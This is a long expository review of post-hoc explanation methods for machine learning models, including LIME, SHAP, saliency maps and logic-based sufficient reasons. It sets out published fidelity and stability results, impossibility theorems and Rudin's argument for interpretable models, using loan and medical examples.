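Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured the fit of LIME's linear surrogate on eight datasets, each with a neural network of four hidden layers as the opaque model. They compared it with their own surrogate, a decision tree whose yes-or-no splits they made gradual so that further training could adjust them. They also measured how similar LIME's explanations were across repeated runs and between neighbouring cases. A similarity of 1 means two explanations give the inputs the same relative weights.

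| Dataset | LIME's fit (R²) | Gradual tree's fit (R²) | LIME: similarity across reruns | LIME: similarity between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.812 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.743 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.830 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.654 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.890 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.834 |
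| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

On Diabetes and Ames Housing, LIME's formula explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, so a linear explanation described those networks fairly well. On the other six datasets it explained less than 56 percent. The gradual tree fitted better on seven of the eight datasets, with the largest improvement on California Housing, but it left more than a third of the variation unexplained on Wine, Digits and Covertype.

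Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME with two successors on five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. LEMON keeps LIME's linear formula but draws the artificial cases from a ball around the applicant. HF-LIME, their own method, also allows a nonlinear formula. On average, LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65 percent lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling closer to the applicant, which did not require a more complicated explanation.

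At the narrowest width, LIME's error ranged from 0.009 to 0.219, depending on the dataset and model. At its default width, the range was 0.025 to 0.985. Because the outputs were probabilities, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, yet LIME's error exceeded that in 4 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. The test put LIME at a disadvantage because Shrestha and his co-authors drew the test cases from a ball, as its rivals do for training, whereas LIME trains on cases from across the data. This may still be the fairer test for someone who was promised a local explanation.

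The successors, LEMON and HF-LIME, also made large errors. For a neural network on the credit data, at the default width, the errors were 0.650 for LIME, 0.321 for LEMON and 0.308 for HF-LIME. Some of the very small errors may be weak evidence of a good explanation. For a simple probabilistic model on the breast cancer data, the errors at a narrower width were 0.263 for LEMON and 0.179 for HF-LIME, and both fell to 0.001 at the default width. Such a sharp improvement in a larger neighbourhood probably means that the model gives nearly the same output almost everywhere in it, which leaves little to explain.

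### An audit that scored 0.62 at every level

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, applied the removal test to models that predict the severity of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 inputs each. They explained 30 test cases with SHAP and LIME and replaced the 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 top-ranked inputs with their averages. Their fidelity score is

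1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top inputs replaced)| / |f(x)|,

averaged over the cases. For XGBoost, a popular type of model that adds up many small decision trees, the score stayed at about 0.62 whether they replaced 3 inputs or 82.

That number means that replacing the inputs changed the model's output by an average of 38 percent, not that the explanations were right 62 percent of the time. The next table restates the published scores this way.

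| Model and method | Change after replacing 3 inputs | 10 inputs | 41 inputs | 82 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost, LIME | 37.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Random forest, SHAP | 14.2% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| Random forest, LIME | 12.5% | 18.9% | 22.5% | 24.3% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 16.1% | 26.6% | 29.7% | 26.5% |
| Neural network, LIME | 1.6% | 4.3% | 22.7% | 26.6% |

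A high score therefore means that the replaced inputs hardly mattered. Ralinirina and colleagues read it the opposite way for the neural network, taking LIME's score of 0.984 as evidence that the three inputs LIME ranked highest are important, but replacing those inputs changed the output by only 1.6 percent. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1 percent, so SHAP seems to have found more influential inputs.

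They attribute XGBoost's constant score to overconfidence, arguing that the model's outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that they shift by about the same amount whichever inputs are removed. The audit cannot confirm this because it did not compare the results with those from removing randomly chosen inputs. The score would also stay constant if the model relied on very few inputs and both methods ranked them in the top three, in which case the explanations would be good. The test therefore could not show whether the rankings for this model were good.

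The dataset was also tiny, with 208 training records and only three in the mildest class. All three original models separated the classes almost perfectly. A bank's model, trained on many more applicants whose outcomes are harder to predict, might behave quite differently.

### Reruns and small changes to the file

LIME samples at random, but in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's experiments its explanations differed little between runs, with a similarity of at least 0.980 on every dataset. Stable explanations can still fit the model poorly. For example, LIME scored 0.999 for stability on California Housing but only 0.297 for fit. The gradual tree fitted the Digits network much better than LIME did (0.577 against 0.243), but its explanations varied more between runs, with a similarity of 0.816.

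Two explanations with a high similarity can also differ in a way that matters to the applicant. Suppose one run gives length of residence a coefficient of 0.30 and debt 0.29, and the next run swaps the two values. The similarity is 0.999, but the "main reason" in the letter changes from length of residence to debt.

Drawing more artificial samples reduces the variation between runs, but it cannot make a linear explanation fit a nonlinear model. Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 on four datasets. LIME's relevance error did not improve with more samples, and with 100,000 it was still higher than the anchored methods' error with 100.

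An explanation that is stable across reruns may still change when the input changes slightly. Koriche and colleagues recount that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that inputs that did not differ meaningfully could receive very different linear explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared the explanation for each case with those for its two nearest neighbours in the data. The similarity between LIME's explanations ranged from 0.654 on Digits to 0.976 on Ames Housing, and on every dataset it was lower than the similarity across reruns.

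Some of these differences may be correct. If a bank refuses everyone whose debt is above a limit, applicants just below and just above it should get different explanations. A low stability score is worrying only if the model treats the two cases alike, and comparing the explanations alone cannot show whether it does.

Ralinirina and colleagues added random noise to each case and scored the stability of its explanation, with 1 meaning no change. SHAP was more stable than LIME on the random forest (0.902 against 0.700) and on XGBoost (0.978 against 0.658), probably because TreeSHAP calculates its values without sampling. On the neural network, where they had to use KernelSHAP, LIME scored higher (0.738 against 0.694).

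The 0.978 for XGBoost may count some explanations as perfectly stable even though they contain no reasons. For some cases in which the model was almost certain, TreeSHAP gave every input a value of zero, which left the stability score undefined. Ralinirina and her co-authors added a tiny constant to every value, which turns a row of zeros into equal shares for all 83 inputs. If the row is still all zeros after the noise, the shares are identical and the comparison gets a perfect score.

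### Disagreement between methods

A bank could avoid variation between runs by using TreeSHAP, but it would still have to choose between TreeSHAP and other methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement between two explanations of the same output, developed measures from the answers, and found that leading methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5.

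A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. In a list of three inputs, swapping the top two gives a correlation of exactly 0.5. The two rankings of the scorecard applicant's factors differ by this swap, with either residence or debt first depending on the comparison group. In a longer list, a correlation below 0.5 requires much more reordering than swapping the top two.

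Krishna and colleagues also asked how practitioners choose when explanation methods conflict, and found that they have no principled, established procedure. They concluded that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations when they decide which models to deploy.

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because methods such as plain gradient maps and KernelSHAP calculate different quantities. They consider disagreement informative only when the methods use the same baseline, the same way of filling in missing inputs and the same distribution of artificial cases. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

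This is a good defence of the methods, and Han and colleagues' result about neighbourhoods supports it. But it does not help the applicant much, because a bank could run several methods, all calculated correctly, and send her whichever list it preferred.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. The choice of method would then matter less, but the explanations could still be unfaithful, because methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake. The paper treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other checks on a model.

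### Models whose reasons are known

When two explanations of a model conflict, researchers can tell which is right only if they already know how the model works. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a linear model, where the correct explanation was known, and found that it identified the right inputs but got their weights wrong.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, give a formula on which a linear surrogate does worse:

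f = a(x₁² − the average of x₁²) + c·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, average zero and have the same spread, and x₁ is as likely to be above zero as the same distance below. A bank's model might work like this if it penalised both unusually low and unusually high values of some input. If both inputs follow the standard bell curve and a and c are 1, the average size of the Shapley value is about 0.97 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂. In the best linear formula, the coefficient of x₁ is 0, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and the coefficient of x₂ is 1. The surrogate leaves out the input that matters more. Its R² is only a third, so in this example the fidelity score does give a warning.

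The late-fee example showed that Shapley values can also go wrong on models whose workings are known. For neural networks, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to check whether attribution methods credit the right inputs, and identifies the choice of baseline as one cause of misleading results.

### Saliency maps and randomised weights

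Nobody knows the true reasons for a large image classifier's outputs, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test of explanations that does not require them. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of the network. For example, the gradient explanation of the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do.

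Adebayo's team randomised the weights progressively until no trained ones remained, and separately randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact. They also compared the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot learn any real connection between images and labels. They measured how much the maps changed using two visual similarity scores and the rank correlation between pixels.

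The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. A radiologist might see a convincing outline of a tumour in such a map, but a network that had learned nothing would have produced the same outline, so the map would be plausible without being faithful to the model.

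*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network also passed the test, with its maps changing when the weights were randomised. For Integrated Gradients on the Inception image classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. Guided Backpropagation may have failed because it modifies the gradients, discarding negative values at each step.

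*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the failures too, arguing that the test's result depends on the task as well as the method. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a good map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence that the method fails.

The researchers therefore built images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that decided the label and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so the test did not favour either method on these tasks. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) likewise reports that every method it compared passed a full randomisation test on a synthetic dataset.

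Passing the randomisation test proves little by itself, since a method that coloured the pixels with the network's weights would pass too. The pictures with several objects are a stricter test, because the map must also mark the right object. But researchers can use this test only when they know in advance which object decides the label, and for a chest X-ray they usually don't know this.

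## Can better methods remove the errors?

Many of the errors described so far come from particular choices, such as LIME's bins or an unsuitable baseline, and better software could avoid them. Some researchers argue that other errors would remain even if the software calculated every value exactly. Two groups have proved theorems about families of explanation methods, and two have questioned whether Shapley values measure what people think they measure.

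### Questions that attributions cannot answer

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether reducing her debt would lower her predicted risk. An auditor may want to know whether a model responds to a certain input at all, such as whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many kinds of model, SHAP values and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee better answers to either question than guessing.

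Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

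To see the problem, suppose a bank predicts risk from debt alone and applicants' debts are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The applicant owes $50,000, and the model gives her a risk of 0.5. Because debt is the only input, any complete method must attribute to it the difference between 0.5 and the average risk. The next table shows this attribution for nine models, which differ in how they treat debts between $40,000 and $60,000 (the rows) and all other debts (the columns).

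| Risk between $40,000 and $60,000 | Risk elsewhere is 0 | Risk elsewhere is 0.5 | Risk elsewhere is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Whether a slightly smaller debt would help her depends only on the row, while the attribution depends only on the column. An attribution of 0 also doesn't mean that debt has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

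Now suppose someone adopts a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls near the applicant. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest rate of correct answers across all the models that behave in one way, and its specificity the lowest rate across all those that behave in the other way. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "falls" gives 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both methods therefore reach the limit without any information about the model.

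The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true of training data. The model must also come from a class containing models that behave in either way near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this condition, but linear models do not. A user who knows that a model is linear and knows the average of each input can work out every coefficient from the Shapley values.

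In Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, the neighbourhood where an explanation fails could be far from the applicant, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns the neighbourhood around her. The latter is still a worst-case result, so a rule that fails on a few contrived models might work on most models that banks train.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over randomly drawn models. Suppose the model is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and we want to explain its output at x = 1. If the input averages 0 and its square averages 0.6, the Shapley value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30 percent of draws, the Shapley value is negative even though increasing x slightly would increase the output. For a family of such models, they prove that the Shapley value and the slope have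 opposite signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to guessing, though these tests were severe because they concerned single pixels.

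### What makes an explanation informative

A more general question is whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the output itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a definition that applies to any kind of explanation. (Another version of the paper is titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*)

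They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the applicant's output eliminates the models that would have given her a different one. Learning the explanation eliminates the models that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if it eliminates at least one further model. It is informative if the models that remain form a less complex set than before, as measured by Rademacher complexity:

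Rₙ(F) = the average of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, and a coin toss sets each σᵢ to +1 or −1. The complexity is high if, for almost any pattern of coin tosses, the set F contains a model whose outputs match it.

An explanation that just repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but trivial. For a linear model, the output and gradient at one point determine the whole model. But if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point reveals almost nothing about the overall trend. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11.

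Günther and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of explanation. An anchor, one of the four, is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income above $65,000", together with the percentage of people satisfying it who get the same decision. They also distinguish a weak counterfactual, which is any file that gets a different decision, from a strong one, which is the nearest such file.

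| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Linear, or a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP values (independent filling) | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor below 100 percent | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
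| Anchor at 100 percent | | A tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result holds for SHAP even though the method averages over the whole dataset. With independent filling, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers. If every input is continuous, a new applicant almost never has exactly the same debt or income as she does. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give new applicants any outputs without changing her SHAP values. The proof does not cover yes-or-no inputs such as a missed payment, which many applicants share.

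The definition also treats any reduction in complexity as informative, however small. Every tree a bank has trained has a finite depth, so SHAP values become informative as soon as the bank states a maximum depth, but they might reveal very little. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure how much an explanation reveals.

An explanation can also be "uninformative" in this sense and still be useful. Some models add up a separate curve for each input. For these, SHAP reports exactly how far the applicant's value on each curve is from the average. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative about such a model if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. An applicant may then learn that two years of residence counted against her, but nothing about how the model would treat three. That is a serious gap if she wants to know what to change, but it matters less for a refusal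 letter, which only has to name the factors that counted. Günther and colleagues respond that explanation methods work by examining the model's behaviour on other cases, so it is reasonable to judge them by what they reveal about those cases.

### An irrelevant input with the largest Shapley value

Another criticism comes from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which uses logic to decide which inputs matter and compares the answer with exact Shapley values. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and irrelevant otherwise.

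One of their classifiers has four yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a bank uses it to send an application to a person for review if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three warning signs is present. A new customer with no warning signs does not get a review. Having none of the signs is enough to rule out a review whether or not she is new, so her being new is irrelevant. The signs are relevant because she would get a review if exactly one of them were present.

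This calculation of the Shapley value for being new assumes that all 16 combinations of inputs are equally common. The classifier sends 3 of the 16 for review, so its average output is 3/16. The effect of learning that she is new depends on how many warning signs are already known to be absent.

| Signs known to be absent | Expected output before | Expected output after learning she is new | Change |
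|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four situations are equally likely across all orders of revealing the inputs, so the irrelevant input's Shapley value is the average change, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four inputs' values must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each warning sign gets about −0.12. The only irrelevant input therefore has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

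Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the number is right for what it measures. The values divide the gap between this output and the average one, and new customers do get more reviews on average. The value for being new is positive because being new made a review more likely, while the absence of warning signs made it less likely. The axioms also give an input a value of zero only if learning it never changes the expected output, and here it does so in three of the four situations. A bank that listed only the inputs pushing towards its decision would correctly list the three warning signs.

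Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument from signs, because being new played no part in causing or changing the output. They also examined all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases, and in 11.7 percent it does so with the same sign. Counted by case, the problem occurs in about 10 percent, and in only 1.1 percent when the signs must match, so looking at signs removes most of the problem but not all of it. An irrelevant input ranks first in about 0.16 percent of cases.

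The counts also give equal weight to every possible classifier, and most of these don't resemble a model trained on real applicants. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but it proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero. A lender that ranked its reasons by Shapley value could omit such an input.

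### What the axioms guarantee and what users ask

Shapley's axioms make his solution unique, but they don't establish that it is the right one for explaining a model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine three of them in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Symmetry gives equal shares to players who contribute equally, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never contributes. Additivity makes a player's share in two games combined equal the sum of its shares in each. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity mathematically convenient but less innocent than the other two.

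Additivity suits models that add up their inputs, but not models that multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, and in one case their values are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and each input is credited with 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the first input raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11.

The values also depend on which inputs someone chooses to count. In the earlier example, a patient with a fever and a cough had 60 points to explain, and each symptom got 30. Suppose the hospital records the cough twice, once at reception and once by a nurse. With conditional filling, the fever gets 33.3 points and each cough entry gets 13.3, although the patient and her score have not changed. Some researchers would avoid this by counting only the orders that reveal a cause before its effects. If the nurse copies the receptionist's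 entry, the copy gets nothing, and the fever and the original cough entry get 30 points each. This method requires knowing which inputs cause which others.

Developers can also exploit the unrealistic combinations that independent filling creates. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

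Even a correct Shapley value may not give people the explanation they need. People usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, but a Shapley explanation compares the output with the average, which may be an output nobody can receive. If a bank's model outputs only 0 or 1, for example, the average could be 0.5. Shapley values can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)² with an average output of 0. At x = 1 the Shapley value is 2, which may suggest that a higher x would help, but the output is already at its maximum and any change in x lowers it.

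### What remains possible

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to someone who sees only the attributions. Anyone who can run the model can answer the same questions directly. To find out whether $2,000 less debt would help, the bank can enter the altered file. To find out whether the model responds to an input at all, it can try n random values in the relevant range and see whether the output moves. This test never detects an effect that isn't there, and its chance of detecting a real one is at least

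1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, each run has a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect, and five runs have a 92 percent chance. The cost rises steeply when inputs can act together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a chance above 90 percent.

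This approach works only for a precise question. "What were the principal reasons?" becomes precise only when someone specifies a comparison, such as with applicants near the pass mark. The approach also requires access to the model, which the bank and perhaps a regulator have but the applicant does not.

Developers can also attach a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative about any function with limited slopes if the developer guarantees that the gradient varies by no more than a given amount within a stated distance of the applicant. A strong counterfactual includes a similar guarantee that no smaller change would alter the decision. The counterfactual software people use searches for a nearby file without proving that it is the nearest, so it provides only weak counterfactuals.

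Koriche and colleagues prove that, for their anchored surrogates, the relevance error (how much the model's output varies among cases that fit the explanation) is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times the fidelity error. k is the number of features in the explanation, and a larger σ keeps the artificial cases closer to the applicant. If σ is 0 and k is 5, the multiplier is 32, which makes the bound useless because neither error is normally above 1. If σ is large enough that the artificial cases differ from the applicant in only about a quarter of their features, the multiplier falls to between four and five. A fidelity error of 0.05 would then limit the relevance error to about 0.25.

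That limit may still be too loose for a loan decision, and it applies only within the chosen neighbourhood. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is also computationally intractable for neural networks in general, so the researchers minimise the fidelity error instead. But their explanations can show the direction of an effect as well as its size. In their example, an applicant gets an 8 percent interest rate because a low debt ratio subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11.

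The remaining possibility is to simplify the model. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful explanations of this kind for every case must already be simple, and they prove this for particular methods and classes of model. A model can be simple in this sense and still be unreadable. Some accurate image classifiers have gradients that change slowly, so a gradient can be informative even though nobody could follow the network's calculations. Researchers don't yet know how slowly the gradients must change for an explanation to be useful in practice. Making a decision tree shallow enough for SHAP values to be informative may also make it short enough to read, and the bank could then show the applicant the path that led to her refusal.

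## Why argue that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models?

If a bank's staff and customers can read its model directly, the bank doesn't need a separate method to explain it. Rudin argues that banks, courts and hospitals should therefore use such models for high-stakes decisions. She presented an early version at a workshop in 2018 and published the full paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019.

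### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that choosing a readable model does not have to mean accepting worse predictions, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or number of arrests). She calls the common belief that a model must be complicated to predict well a myth. She reproduces a chart of the supposed trade-off from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on any data.

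Her own experience was different on a project that used records going back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. The team made larger gains by reading its models, finding false assumptions and mistakes in the data, and processing the data again. The most accurate models it found used few inputs. She also expects that when many models predict about equally well, at least one will be interpretable.

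Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards, because such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to the model would equal the model, and the institution could use it and discard the original. Any explanation of a model that is still opaque must therefore misrepresent it somewhere. If a surrogate model's explanations are right 90 percent of the time, nobody knows which ones to distrust, and she concludes that nobody can trust the original model either.

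Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. For example, the saliency maps of one image for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label looks almost the same.

Opaque scores are also hard to combine with facts that are not in the database. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves. She suspects many don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the charge will give the charge too little weight. Judges could avoid this mistake if they could read the formula and see that the charge was missing.

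Finally, complicated procedures produce mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in. If they get 1 percent of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), which fits Rudin's statement that more than half would. Two defendants with identical histories could get different bail decisions because of a typing mistake. If the institution adds an explanation model, anyone looking for a fault has two models to check.

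The argument about typing errors counts against long questionnaires more than against opacity. A published scorecard with 130 questions would involve as many typing errors as an opaque model that used the same questions, although a defendant could recalculate the score and find the errors that mattered. If 1 percent of answers are mistyped, only about 3 percent of forms for an opaque model with three inputs would contain an error.

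The conclusion depends most on how accurate interpretable models are. If an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, the opaque model has no advantage to offset its drawbacks, and the institution should replace it even if its explanations are fairly good. If the interpretable model predicts worse, someone has to decide whether interpretability is worth the extra mistakes. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem might require an opaque model, but says she has never encountered one.

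### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the opaque model's behaviour. Her inference is sound for a surrogate that gives an output for everybody, because such a surrogate either matches the model everywhere or is wrong about someone. But an explanation doesn't have to cover everybody. Suppose a bank's model refuses all applicants under 18 and runs a neural network on the rest. The bank tells a 17-year-old, "We refused you because you are under 18." The underlying rule, that the model refuses everyone under 18, is true for every input the model could receive. It is incomplete because it doesn't describe how the model treats older applicants, so the bank could not use it in place of the model.

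The 90 percent argument also needs correcting, because the bank can compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's, see which tenth of applicants the surrogate gets wrong, and withhold those explanations. A surrogate like the one that predicts arrest from race is a more serious problem, because comparing outputs can't reveal that its reasons are wrong.

A bad explanation also does not show that the model itself predicts badly. A bank can test its model on past applicants without explaining it. But these tests can mislead. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. A network like that might do well in tests and fail at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem, so she concedes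 that post-hoc explanations can reveal some faults.

Rudin herself gives an example of a short explanation that is always true. In an appendix, she describes a model that refuses a loan if any of these conditions holds:

- the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade;
- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

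A bank that turns down an applicant needs to show her only one condition that she meets and that guarantees the refusal whatever else is in her file. Rudin calls this a "defining reason". One would be enough even if the model had hundreds of conditions. Rudin presents this as an advantage of interpretable models, but an opaque model's output can also have a reason that guarantees it. It is difficult, however, to find that reason and prove that the guarantee holds.

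### Reasons with a guarantee

Researchers have developed methods from logic to do this. They call the result a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys the field. For a model κ and a case v, a set S of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible case x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The explanation must also be minimal, so that dropping any input from S would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang used these sets to decide which inputs were relevant in their criticism of Shapley values.

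To find a sufficient reason, the software starts with every input fixed at the applicant's value. It frees one input at a time and asks whether any values of the freed inputs could change the decision. If so, it fixes that input again, and otherwise it leaves it out. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, describe the procedure for boosted trees such as XGBoost. One of their examples is a tree with these outputs:

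| Age | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Any | −2 |
| 25 to 29 | Any | 3 |
| 30 or over | Under 50,000 | 1 |
| 30 or over | 50,000 or more | −1 |

Treat this tree as the whole model, and let a bank refuse anyone whose score is below zero. A 22-year-old with an income of 60,000 scores −2. If the software frees her age, it finds that a 27-year-old with the same income would score 3, so age must stay fixed. If it frees her income, every 22-year-old still scores −2, so income drops out. Her sufficient reason is her age. A 40-year-old with the same income scores −1, and changing either input could reverse the decision, so his reason needs both. (A real lender could not simply use this rule, since the law restricts the use of age.)

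A boosted model may contain hundreds of trees, too many to check by eye, so the software translates every path into a logical statement and passes the statements to a solver. The solver is a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

Marques-Silva reports that finding one such reason is fast for decision trees and several other simple classifiers. It is computationally hard in the worst case for random forests and other groups of trees, though solvers can often do it in practice. Medium-sized and large neural networks have been difficult to handle since the first attempts in 2019.

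Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, made progress on networks that classify images by accepting a weaker guarantee. The output must stay the same only while each pixel outside the explanation changes by a small amount, at most 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. They compared an existing method, VERIX+, with a version in which FAME first discards many irrelevant pixels:

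| Network | Pixels in explanation, VERIX+ | Seconds | Pixels in explanation, FAME then VERIX+ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

The waiting times are tolerable, but most people could not use a list of more than 100 pixels as a reason. The guarantee is also narrow, because it does not cover the same digit written differently.

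Explanations for tables of data are shorter. For two people in a census dataset with 14 inputs, Chagas and colleagues found sufficient reasons with seven and five inputs. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, so the longer list is near the limit. The guarantee applies only to the decision, not to the model's confidence. In the five-input case, the model was 98 percent confident, but someone else who matched all five inputs could receive the same decision with only 51 percent confidence. A different list of six inputs guaranteed at least 89 percent confidence.

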